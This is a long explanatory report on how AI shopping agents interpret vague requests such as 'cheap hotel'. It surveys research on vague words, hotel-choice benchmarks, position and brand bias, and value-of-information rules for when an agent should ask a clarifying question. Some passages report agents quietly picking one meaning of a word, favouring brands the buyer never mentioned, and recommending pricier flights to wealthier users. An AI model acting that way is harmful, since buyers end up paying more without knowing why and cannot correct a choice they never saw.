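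Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the results more varied but did not separate the words any better. The ten words had six different medians instead of five, and the model refused to make a change in 103 of the 300 runs with a starting value of 89%. The model set more than one value for 69% of the combinations of word and starting value, up from 24%. Two buyers who make the same request may therefore get different results.

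The experiment covers one model, one invented company and only requests for more, so "slightly less" could work differently. Tabach ordered the words by judgment, and only three of them appear in the grammar book that inspired the scale. The most important limit is the lack of a human baseline. Many people might also treat "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" as the same, in which case the model would be right to do so. The ten words are also degree modifiers, which describe how much to change something, whereas "cheap" calls for a threshold. The experiment didn't test whether Haiku handles thresholds better or worse.

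### Comparisons with people

Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, compared how models and people interpret words including "slightly" and "somewhat". They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in English and Chinese. For example, they stated that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked whether a plant of some other height between 60 and 140 cm would be slightly tall, very tall and so on. Forty people answered in English and 80 in Chinese.

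People and most models agreed that "very" and "extremely" require a taller plant, but they disagreed about weakening words such as "slightly". People accepted "slightly tall" most often for plants of medium height, around 110 cm, and less often for taller ones, while the models accepted it more readily the taller the plant was. If a buyer asks for a "somewhat cheap" hotel, an agent with the same tendency would consider A an excellent match at 55 euros a night, although the buyer may have wanted to avoid the cheapest places.

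This suggests that at least some of what Tabach observed is a weakness of models, since people give "slightly" a narrower meaning than models do. Gao and colleagues also tested phrases such as "not very tall", but they collected no human answers for these, so their study can't show whether newer models still have the trouble with negation that Lipkin and colleagues found in 2023.

Researchers have studied for decades what numbers people attach to words for probability. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such expressions, including "unlikely", "possible" and "almost certain", and compared the results with a 1990 summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave matching numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other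 words somewhat higher numbers than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

They also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. If 30 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 20, the error is 10. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that Tabach tested, averaged 15.0. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 25. Haiku's results may therefore be more representative of small models than of the larger ones that a company might choose for an agent that spends money.

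Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report much larger differences from people. "Very likely" has a value of 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o, and "likely" has 0.655 for people and 0 for GPT-4o. They had the model answer science questions with such phrases and gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answer was correct, rather than asking the model what the words mean. A value of 0 for "likely" means that the phrase was a sign of a wrong answer. The fitting used only 300 questions from this set, so the value of a single phrase may depend on a handful of answers.

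The two studies are consistent if a model can interpret a word much as people do and still use it unreliably when describing its own answers. If a buyer reads that a hotel is "very likely" to accept a late arrival, Petridis and colleagues would expect the buyer to take the phrase as slightly less certain than the probability the model assigns to it. The results of Duan and colleagues suggest that the claim may be wrong far more often than the phrase implies.

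### Settling the word without telling the buyer

The studies so far examine whether a model chooses the right number. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that the choice itself can be harmful, even if the number is reasonable. Ambiguity collapse is their term for a model settling on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the deliberation and debate through which people would normally decide. They count vague words such as "tall" as ambiguous.

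They see three differences between using a model to interpret vague words and the way people settle them every day. A model is always available and costs little, so it can apply the same interpretation to a huge number of cases. People tend to treat its output as the answer, but are more likely to think further about another person's opinion. A court or medical body that defines a term has a procedure, named authors and often a way to appeal, which a model usually lacks.

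Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books containing "sex acts", because a state law prohibited such books. A yes or no answer hides that a book such as the Bible is a borderline case. They acknowledge that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful, and they consider this a problem only if it leads to one of the harms they describe. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often such harm occurs.

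A hotel booking is a good test because the wording is ordinary and the stakes are small. Suppose the agent takes "cheap" to mean at most 100 euros and "near" to mean within 2 km, without telling the user. It then books hotel D and writes, "I've booked a cheap hotel near the center."

The buyer does not see the alternatives. Some buyers would pay 25 euros more for hotel F to save about 19 minutes of walking on each day with one trip to the center and back, but the message gives them no reason to look for it. The buyer also can't tell which hotels were borderline. F is 10 euros above the price limit and E is 200 meters beyond the distance limit, but the agent treats both just like J. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that users of such systems may need a brief account of why a case is unclear. For this booking, one more sentence would be enough: "F is closer but costs 110 euros."

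The message also presents a value judgment as a fact, which the three authors call normative smuggling. In their example, a manager asks a model for the most qualified candidate and receives a name, without learning whether the model valued productivity or leadership more. In the hotel example, the agent has decided how much money a shorter walk is worth. A buyer who reads "a cheap hotel near the center" will probably assume that D simply matched the request. But the confirmation shows the price and address, so the buyer can discover a poor choice more easily than the manager can.

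Another concern is that people no longer work out what they want. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants read about schools, visited them and formed their own idea of what made one good. A ranking let them skip this. An agent may do the same for hotel buyers, who might realize only when comparing D and F that a short walk matters to them. But many people use an agent because they don't want to think about a one-night stay, so for them skipping the comparison is a benefit. The loss is greater for a honeymoon or a month in a new city.

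The argument about authority applies least. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that companies end up deciding the meaning of words such as "democracy" or "hate speech", which citizens and courts should debate. What one traveler considers cheap doesn't need public debate. The buyer pays and can say what "cheap" means for this trip, so the agent only needs to state its interpretation while the buyer can still correct it.

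Human travel agents would draw the line for "cheap" in different places, but models may agree more. Gao and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between the judgments of five models from different developers. If many people used agents and most of those agents set the limit at 100 euros, a hotel that charged 101 would disappear from many searches at once, and hotels would have a reason to charge 99. It is uncertain whether models would agree as closely on prices. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their numbers, each model became more consistent with itself, but the models differed more from one another.

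## What models book when the price is left open

Often more than one hotel meets the limits, as D and F did with 120 euros and 2 km. The buyer's request doesn't settle which one to book, so the choice depends on how the agent's language model weighs 25 euros against a shorter walk or better reviews. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how 28 language models from eight developers make such choices. Its main prompt contained no word such as "cheap", so the results show what models book by default, not how they respond to such words.

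### Pairs of New York hotels

Kireyev, of the London School of Economics, collected profiles of 179 real hotels in New York City from four booking websites. Prices ranged from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each hotel's star rating, neighborhood, chain and amenities stayed the same, but its price, room type, review score, number of reviews, cancellation terms and breakfast could change each time it appeared, within limits based on the real listing. These changes help separate the effect of the price from that of the hotel itself.

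He combined the hotels into 1,800 tasks with two options and 1,800 with three. In the prompt, he told the model that it was booking a room in New York for one night, described the options and asked for a single letter in reply. He gave no budget and did not describe the traveler. Each model did every task twice at temperature 0, with the hotels in a different order the second time. The main results come from the tasks with two options.

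One task offered a choice between a three-star hotel near Times Square for $148, with a review score of 8.0 out of 10, and a four-star hotel nearby for $281, with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose the cheaper hotel. Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and two others chose the more expensive one. A traveler could reasonably want either, so the benchmark has no correct answers.

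### The logit formula

To turn these choices into numbers, Kireyev fitted a logit model for each language model. Economists use this kind of formula to infer from people's choices how much each feature of a product matters to them. Slightly simplified, it gives the probability that a language model books hotel A rather than hotel B:

v = c + β₁ × (ln price(A) − ln price(B)) + β₂ × (review(A) − review(B)) + other differences

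probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

The other differences include stars, room type and breakfast. The probability of choosing A is 50% if v is 0, 73% if v is 1 and 98% if v is 4. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ show how strongly price and review score affect the choice. The constant c measures any tendency to pick the first hotel on the page. Since the model gets each pair in both orders, this tendency doesn't distort the other coefficients.

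The price coefficient β₁ is −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for Phi-4 Mini. Their review coefficients, calculated from the published figures, are almost the same, at about 3.0 and 3.3. In the Times Square task, the logarithms of the two prices differ by 0.64. For GPT-5.4, the lower price adds 7.02 × 0.64 = 4.5 to v for the $148 hotel, and the lower review score subtracts 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. The total is 3.9, so the model chooses the cheaper hotel with a probability of 98%. For Phi-4 Mini, the price adds 0.5 and the reviews subtract 0.65, so the probability is 46%. This calculation leaves out the more expensive hotel's extra star, which makes that hotel even more attractive.

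### Reading a willingness to pay from two coefficients

The coefficients mix up two things, what a model favors and how consistently it favors it. Suppose every coefficient doubles. A hotel that the model chose 73% of the time would then win 88% of the time, but the trade-off between price and reviews would be the same. Dividing one coefficient by the other removes this effect:

willingness to pay = (β₂ / |β₁|) × $250

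Willingness to pay is the extra price that offsets one additional review point for a room costing about $250, which Kireyev uses as a typical rate. The formula needs a reference price because it uses logarithms, so ten dollars matter more for a cheap room than for an expensive one. For GPT-5.4, it gives (3.0 / 7.02) × 250 = $107. A language model has no money of its own, so "willingness to pay" only describes the pattern in its choices. The figure is a rate for small differences. A hotel scoring a tenth of a point higher could cost about $11 more before GPT-5.4 became more likely to book the other one.

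The table shows six of the twenty models whose coefficients were reliable enough for this calculation. Its last column applies the formula to hotels D (85 euros) and F (110 euros). It gives how many more review points F needs than D before the model is more likely to book F, if the two are otherwise alike. The formula depends on the ratio of the prices, so it also works in euros.

| Model | Price coefficient β₁ | Value of one review point | Lead that F needs over D |
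|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | $68 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 | 0.06 |

If D scored 8.0 and F scored 8.2, the first four models would be more likely to book D, and the last two would be more likely to book F. Both hotels meet the same limits, so two agents could interpret "cheap" identically and still book rooms whose prices differ by 25 euros. The score leads F needs are rough estimates. Kireyev also tried a version of the formula with plain dollars instead of logarithms, which fitted the most price-sensitive models better. In that version, 25 euros would probably count for less at these low prices, and F would need a smaller lead.

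On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A company that booked 1,000 nights would pay $146,000 more with Phi-4 Mini, though it would get better-rated hotels. Even among the models that chose most consistently, averages ranged from $247 to $346.

People seem to value reviews much less than the models do. Studies of how hotel prices change with review scores put the value of one point at roughly $2 to $22 for a $250 room, and estimates from actual bookings run from nothing to about $61. Even the lowest of the twenty models, Gemma2 9B, is above that range, and the median model values a point at $269. Kireyev cautions that these studies measured different things. Hotel prices also reflect supply, and people searching a website don't see every option fully described side by side. He also did not give his tasks to people, so the spread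 between models, which all faced the same choices, is better evidence than the gap between models and people.

Some models responded to price in less regular ways. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were nearly indifferent to price up to about $200, then became less likely to book as it rose, as if they had a threshold for "expensive". GPT-5.4 Nano was more likely to choose rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of prices than in the cheapest tenth, possibly because it treated a very low price as a sign of poor quality. A buyer who asked for a cheap room might share that suspicion, or might still want one of the cheapest rooms.

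### Models that book the first hotel on the list

Kireyev excluded five of the 28 models from these comparisons because they mostly booked whichever hotel was listed first. Llama 3.2 1B did so every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B in at least 98% of cases, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 88%. He set the cutoff at 85%, and the next-highest model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, was at 81%. The five excluded models are all small open-weight models. They answered in the right format, but their choice of hotel changed when the order did.

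Such a model's booking depends on how the website orders the ten hotels. If the website sorts them by price, the model books A at 55 euros and can appear to understand "cheap". If the website sorts them by distance from the center, the same request leads the model to book J at 320 euros.

Larger models also have this problem. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a simulated shop page with eight products in two rows, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices and ratings. All three models favored the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product up from the bottom row multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4. The models differed in the columns they favored, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favored the bottom row before Google replaced it with the official release. Telling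 the models to ignore position made no significant difference. Neither did replacing the page with a plain list of product data, so the page layout was not the only cause.

Allouah and colleagues also made one product slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Newer models did better, but GPT-4.1 still missed a small discount about 9% of the time. The prompt contained no instruction to find the lowest price, but a shopper choosing among eight otherwise identical staplers has little reason to pay more.

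### Capability, developer and brand

More capable models chose more consistently in Kireyev's test. The Artificial Analysis index, a public score of general ability, covered 18 of the 23 remaining models. Among those, it had a correlation of 0.63 with how well the logit formula explained a model's choices and 0.71 with the size of the model's price coefficient, but no reliable relation to willingness to pay. A stronger model is therefore more likely to have clear preferences, but its score can't be used to predict whether it will book the cheaper hotel or the better-rated one. The models also differ in many other ways, including their training data, so these correlations don't show what makes a model consistent.

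Knowing a model's developer doesn't help much either. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the largest model valued a review point at $107, Mini at $222 and Nano at $500. A company that switches its agent from GPT-5.4 to Nano to cut computing costs may pay more for rooms.

Models also differed in how they treated hotel chains. After accounting for price and quality, 11 of the 23 models favored all five of the chains tested over independent hotels. The number fell to seven when Kireyev also accounted for neighborhood. GPT-5.4 had the strongest preference, for Wyndham hotels. Even after accounting for neighborhood, its odds of booking a Wyndham were more than three times those of booking a comparable independent hotel. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different developers. A buyer who asked for "a cheap hotel" did not mention brands, so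 a model's brand preference would affect the booking without the buyer knowing.

### Changes to the prompt

Kireyev tested whether the results depended on the wording by giving six models variations of the prompt. One added a sentence asking the model to book for a "value-conscious" client. Another let the model reason in writing before it answered (chain of thought). The table shows the value of one review point under each condition. The neutral figures differ slightly from those above because he recalculated them for a subset of the tasks.

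| Model | Neutral prompt | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $632 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

The value-conscious client is the closest the test comes to a price word. For this client, all six models gave more weight to reviews relative to price, the opposite of what many buyers would expect. In four of them, the price coefficient itself moved toward zero, for Gemma2 9B from −5.56 to −2.01. "Value" can mean a low price or good quality for the money, and the models apparently took it in the second sense. When Allouah and colleagues told their models that the shopper was "price-sensitive", price had more influence on the choice, as intended, although position still mattered.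 The two studies tested different models and products, but they suggest that neither phrase is a safe guide to what "cheap" would do.

Reasoning before answering lowered the value of a review point in all five models that tried it, whereas the value-conscious client raised it. Phi-4 Mini's value had been by far the highest but fell below GPT-5.4 Mini's. Since many agents reason before they act, the figures from one-letter answers may overstate how much they would pay for better reviews. Reasoning also changed the order of the models more than the other conditions did, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the one from the neutral prompt.

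Other changes mattered less. Presenting the hotels as structured data, or moving the price to the top of each description, changed the dollar amounts but barely changed the order of the six models. At a temperature of 0.7, four of the five models that had taken the first hotel still took it in at least 89% of cases, while Qwen3 0.6B chose almost at random.

Kireyev also tested five models on 300 tasks with five hotels each, which is closer to a real search page. He used the coefficients he had estimated from pairs of hotels to predict which hotel each model would book. The predictions were right 42 to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The coefficients are therefore useful for longer lists, but not accurate enough to predict a single booking with confidence.

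All of this evidence comes from hotels in one city, and Kireyev does not claim that it holds for flights or groceries. The models also received complete descriptions in a single message. He did not test agents that search for hotels themselves or talk with the buyer over several messages.

### Repeated requests and other models

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that repeating the same request changed the recommended products and kept turning up new sources. It also warns that tests through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model, may not reflect what consumers see in the app. Results like Kireyev's therefore describe a model under fixed conditions, and a shopping service built on it may behave differently.

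Some of the variation may come from the search rather than the model's choice. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* reports a small test that controlled for this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 the same saved first 20 results for "coffee beans" 50 times each, with no budget or preferences. Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times, on the grounds that it would suit most people. The other two favored the dark roast with the most reviews. The three models did not all choose the same product in any of the test's six searches. This was one writer's test, but it included newer models than Kireyev's and found the same kind of difference among one developer's models.

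### Requests that mention price

According to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffee products. The models had to request details such as price and package weight one at a time. They chose the right product in 94% of sessions when clearly instructed to find the lowest price per weight, and in 89% when the instruction was vaguer. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, those rates fell to 83% and 29%. Under the vague instruction, the models often didn't request the weight, which is needed to compare unit prices.

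The $10 fee is artificial, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But an agent faces a milder version of the same problem when it has to open a separate page to find a hotel's breakfast price or local taxes. A request for "something cheap" may give the agent less reason to check than a request for the lowest total cost.

What an agent knows about its buyer can also affect the price of what it recommends. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes a preprint by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, who gave 13 models fictional user profiles. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost an average of $198 more to wealthy users than to poor ones, and GPT-5 flights that cost $107 more. When the user asked for the most affordable flight, the gap shrank to $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21 for GPT-5, but grew from $177 to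 $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A higher limit may be reasonable when a wealthy buyer asks for a "cheap" flight, since that buyer may compare it with more expensive ones. It isn't reasonable for "the most affordable flight", because the lowest fare is the same for everyone. The difference of about $20 that remained for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 is therefore more clearly a mistake than the differences of $198 and $107 were.

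### An experiment on the word "cheap"

None of these studies compares a request for "a hotel" with a request for "a cheap hotel" with everything else the same. Kireyev's tasks would suit such a test, because only one sentence of the prompt has to change. Each model could receive the same pairs with five requests: "a hotel", "a cheap hotel", "the cheapest hotel", "a hotel under 200 dollars" and "a nice hotel". The last would show how much the choices shift when the request contains any adjective. With 1,800 pairs in both orders, each model would give 18,000 answers.

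Researchers could then use the logit formula to tell which sense of "cheap" a model uses. If the model treats the word as "the cheaper the better", price should gain weight relative to reviews at every price level. If it treats the word as a limit, it should choose hotels above some price much less often, and this drop should be missing when the request is just for "a hotel". Researchers would have to compare willingness to pay as well as price coefficients, because a larger price coefficient might only mean that the word makes the model's choices more consistent.

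Lists of five hotels would then test whether the price limit for "cheap" depends on the other hotels listed. If a model books $180 rooms as cheap among luxury hotels but avoids them among budget hotels, it is judging prices against the other options. People would need to do the same tasks with the same requests to show whether a model reacts to "cheap" too strongly or too weakly.

The size of the effect would matter as much as its direction. Suppose "cheap" doubled a model's price coefficient and left its review coefficient unchanged. GPT-5.4 would then be more likely to book F than D only if F scored more than 1.2 points higher, which would probably satisfy most buyers. For Phi-4 Mini the threshold would be only 0.12 points, so it would still pay 25 euros more for a barely better score.

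## When a question is worth its cost

Two agents that both take "cheap" to mean at most 120 euros can still book different hotels, because their language models weigh price and reviews differently. The buyer could settle the choice by answering a question, but reading it and replying takes time, and many people use an agent to avoid such messages. An agent should therefore ask only if the value of information exceeds this burden. The value of information is how much learning the answer first would reduce the expected loss from the decision.

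### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An early version of this rule appears in Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on p, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

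Horvitz compared these options by their expected utility. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, depending on what the program does and whether the user wanted help:

expected utility = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if not)

The values in this table are invented.

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | below 33% |
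| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 33 to 67% |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 | above 67% |

Asking is never the best outcome in hindsight, but it is a good compromise when the user's goal is uncertain. How sure the program should be before acting also depends on the situation. If an unwanted calendar window is worth 0 to a user who is concentrating on something else, the program should open the calendar only when the probability that the user wants it is above 75%.

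Horvitz compared whole options and did not calculate a separate value for the answer. Decision theorists had already calculated such values. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Schlaifer for the version that measures the benefit in money.

### The formula

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the theory to language-model agents. They use utilities, but the rule is the same with losses:

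V(q) = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Σ P(y | q) × minₐ E[L(a, θ) | y]

Ask q if V(q) > c(q).

- q is the question, and V(q) is the value of information.
- a is a purchase the agent could make.
- θ is the buyer's threshold, here the highest price they would call cheap.
- L(a, θ) is the loss if the agent makes purchase a and the buyer's threshold is θ.
- E is the average over all thresholds, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.
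- y is a possible answer, P(y | q) is its probability, and Σ adds up over all answers.
- c(q) is what the question costs the buyer, in the same unit as the loss.

The term before the minus sign is the expected loss of the best purchase the agent can make without asking. To calculate the term after it, the agent updates its probabilities for each possible answer, picks the best purchase in that case and averages the remaining losses. V(q) can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and buy what it would have bought without asking.

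Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities. The model lists what the user might want, predicts how a user with each wish would reply to a question, and estimates the probabilities again after each predicted reply. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and stops when no question is worth its cost. They limit the agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions because open-ended ones have too many possible replies to calculate.

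### Two hotels and two possible ceilings

Suppose only hotels C (75 euros, 3.0 km) and F (110 euros, 1.0 km) still have rooms. The agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the buyer's ceiling being 80 euros and 0.7 to its being 120 euros.

| Booking | Loss if the ceiling is 80 euros | Loss if the ceiling is 120 euros | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 20 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |

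A buyer with a ceiling of 80 euros who ends up in F pays 30 euros too much, and the table adds 10 euros for the trouble this causes. If a buyer with a ceiling of 120 euros, such as the business traveler whose employer pays, ends up in C, the only loss is 48 more minutes of walking per round trip to the center, which the table counts as 20 euros.

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book F, which has an expected loss of 12 euros. If it asks and the buyer always answers correctly, it books C for a ceiling of 80 euros and F for a ceiling of 120, and the loss is zero. The answer is therefore worth 12 euros. *The value of information*, a set of lecture notes from Linköping University, gives the general result that the value of perfect information equals the expected loss of the best decision without it.

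Suppose the buyer values the effort of answering the question at 4 euros. The question is worth 12 euros, so the agent should ask, even though its first choice is right 70% of the time. In this example, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of the lower ceiling is between 10% and 80%. Below 10%, the agent should book F without asking, and above 80% it should book C. LookOut has the same kind of limits.

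### What makes an answer valuable

Each row below changes one thing in the example and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Expected loss of C | Expected loss of F | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| The lower ceiling has a probability of 0.05 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| The ceiling is 115 or 150 euros | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The stay lasts five nights, and all losses are five times as large | 70 | 60 | 60 |
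| The buyer can cancel F, which cuts its possible loss to 10 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| The buyer's answer is right 80% of the time | 14 | 12 | 6.8 |

Uncertainty about the ceiling matters only if it could change the booking. In the third row, the agent may not know whether the ceiling is 115 or 150 euros, but F is acceptable either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, because they can favor a question whose answer would not change the result. In its tests on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, these methods were about as accurate as the paper's own method but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

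A longer stay makes the answer more valuable, but the question still costs 4 euros. Dong and colleagues built a similar difference in stakes into a guessing game, where naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. Their agent kept asking about the disease even when an answer was only moderately informative.

Whether the buyer can undo the purchase matters as much as its size. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can usually see and correct a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's mistake persists outside the conversation and can affect later steps. If the agent books a nonrefundable room at F and then a restaurant around the corner, the buyer has to change both. In the example, an answer is worth 12 euros if the buyer can't cancel but only 3 if they can, which is less than the question costs. The 3-euro figure is correct only if C still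 has a room when the buyer cancels F.

Finally, the buyer has to know the answer. Suppose they give the wrong ceiling in 20% of cases. They then say "80 euros" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Their ceiling really is 80 in 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of these cases, so the agent should book C. If they say "120 euros", it really is 120 in 90% of cases, and the agent should book F. The remaining expected loss comes from the wrong answers:

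0.7 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.80 + 2.40 = 5.20 euros

So the answer is worth 12 − 5.20 = 6.80 euros. If the buyer were right less than about 54% of the time, the agent should book F whatever they said, so asking would be pointless.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, also treats a question as having a fixed cost and a fixed chance of a wrong answer, though it warns that the fixed chance may be unrealistic. It also notes a circularity, because what the user confirms when asked partly defines the user's preference. The same problem affects "cheap" when the buyer makes up a ceiling on the spot. A practical test of an 80-euro ceiling is whether the buyer would still turn down F after seeing both hotels.

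### Which question to ask

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the value of information to choose among questions. They worked with posts from online forums about Ubuntu, Unix and other computer topics, where people often have to ask for missing details before they can help. They scored each question by

value of question = Σ (probability of each answer) × (usefulness of the post with that answer added)

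"Learning to Ask Good Questions" gives the example of a user who needs help with settings on an Ubuntu computer. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the user can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking for the make of the wifi card would not help. Asking whether the user runs one exact version, down to the kernel number, is too specific, because a "no" would rule out very little. Similarly, "Is your limit exactly 80 euros?" is a poor question for a hotel agent, while "Is 110 euros a night too much?" helps it choose between F and C.

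Rao and Daumé's method always selects a best question, because its score doesn't account for the burden of asking or the option of acting without an answer. A purchasing agent needs to consider both. But it may not need to find the perfect question. When they had pairs of experts choose among ten questions for each of 500 posts, the two experts rarely agreed on the single best one (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), though one expert's best question was usually at least acceptable to the other (0.87).

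For the two hotels, the agent's obvious question is "How much is cheap?" It can ask this before searching, and the answer may be useful for later trips. But a buyer may reply "around 100", which is above C's price and 10 euros below F's. If half of all buyers say this whatever their real limit is, the agent learns nothing from half of the answers, and the question is worth 6 euros instead of 12.

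The agent can instead show both options: "C costs 75 euros and is a 36-minute walk from the center. F costs 110 euros and is a 12-minute walk. Which would you like?" The buyer doesn't need to have a number in mind, and one who picks F shows they would pay at least 17.50 euros for each kilometer saved. But this question takes longer to read, and the buyer may miss a better hotel if the agent chose the two options badly. A shorter version is "F is closer to the center but costs 110 euros. Is that too much?" *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a study of AI agents in meetings, recommends yes/no questions because they take the least effort to answer.

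The agent has to search before it can offer options with prices. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the inputs kept some value until about halfway. Searching for a hotel before asking does little harm because a search doesn't commit the buyer to anything. If the agent will also book a nonrefundable flight, it has to ask before booking it, since the buyer might have chosen other dates to get a cheaper room.

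### Booking a refundable room instead

The agent can also book F at a refundable rate and write, "I took cheap to mean at most 120 euros. You can cancel free of charge until Friday." *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle missing information, describes this as proceeding with flagged assumptions.

Acting without asking has an expected loss of 3 euros, so it is better than asking a question that costs 4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their program, REVOIR, with users simulated by a language model. REVOIR compares asking with acting and being corrected afterwards. In tests with a small Llama model, it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer than when its first answer was final. All the other methods they tested asked more. However, correcting a factual answer is easier than canceling a room, and they have not yet tested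 REVOIR with real people.

The advantage of the refundable room depends on the buyer reading the message. A buyer with a ceiling of 80 euros who overlooks it loses 40 euros instead of 10. If one such buyer in nine overlooks it, the expected loss reaches 4 euros, and asking is just as good. A higher price for the refundable rate also reduces the advantage. If the hotel charges 5 euros extra, a buyer who keeps the room loses those 5 euros, so the expected loss rises to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.50 euros, and the agent should ask.

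The buyer may also be unavailable, for example on a flight. When a software agent can't reach anyone, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends allowing only reversible actions. It suggests asking when a case is unlike earlier ones. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should check before making its first four-figure refund. An agent that has only booked rooms around 80 euros for a buyer likewise has little basis for booking hotel J at 320 without asking.

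### Guessed probabilities

The 0.3 probability in the example is a guess, and the agent can't check it against this buyer's real ceiling. Often the exact number doesn't matter. If a question costs 4 euros, the agent should ask at any probability between 10% and 80%. If it costs 10 euros, the agent should ask only between 25% and 50%, so a moderate error in the guess can lead to the wrong decision.

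Overconfidence is a more serious problem. A language model that puts the probability of the lower ceiling at 0.05 when it should be 0.3 calculates that the answer is worth 2 euros instead of 12, and doesn't ask. This error is plausible because models' answers varied less than people's in the guessing game with scales such as cheap to expensive. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Errors can also make a model ask too many questions. When Dong and colleagues set a very high penalty per question in one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

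The losses are guesses too. Adding them up in euros assumes that losing 40 euros is twice as bad as losing 20, which may not be true for a buyer with little money. If F's loss counts as 60 instead of 40, its expected loss rises to 18 euros. C is then the better booking if the agent doesn't ask, and an answer is worth 14 euros.

An agent could skip the calculation and let its language model decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with models that reason before they respond. Above low reasoning effort, the models asked very few questions. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they needed more information.

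### The cost of interrupting different people

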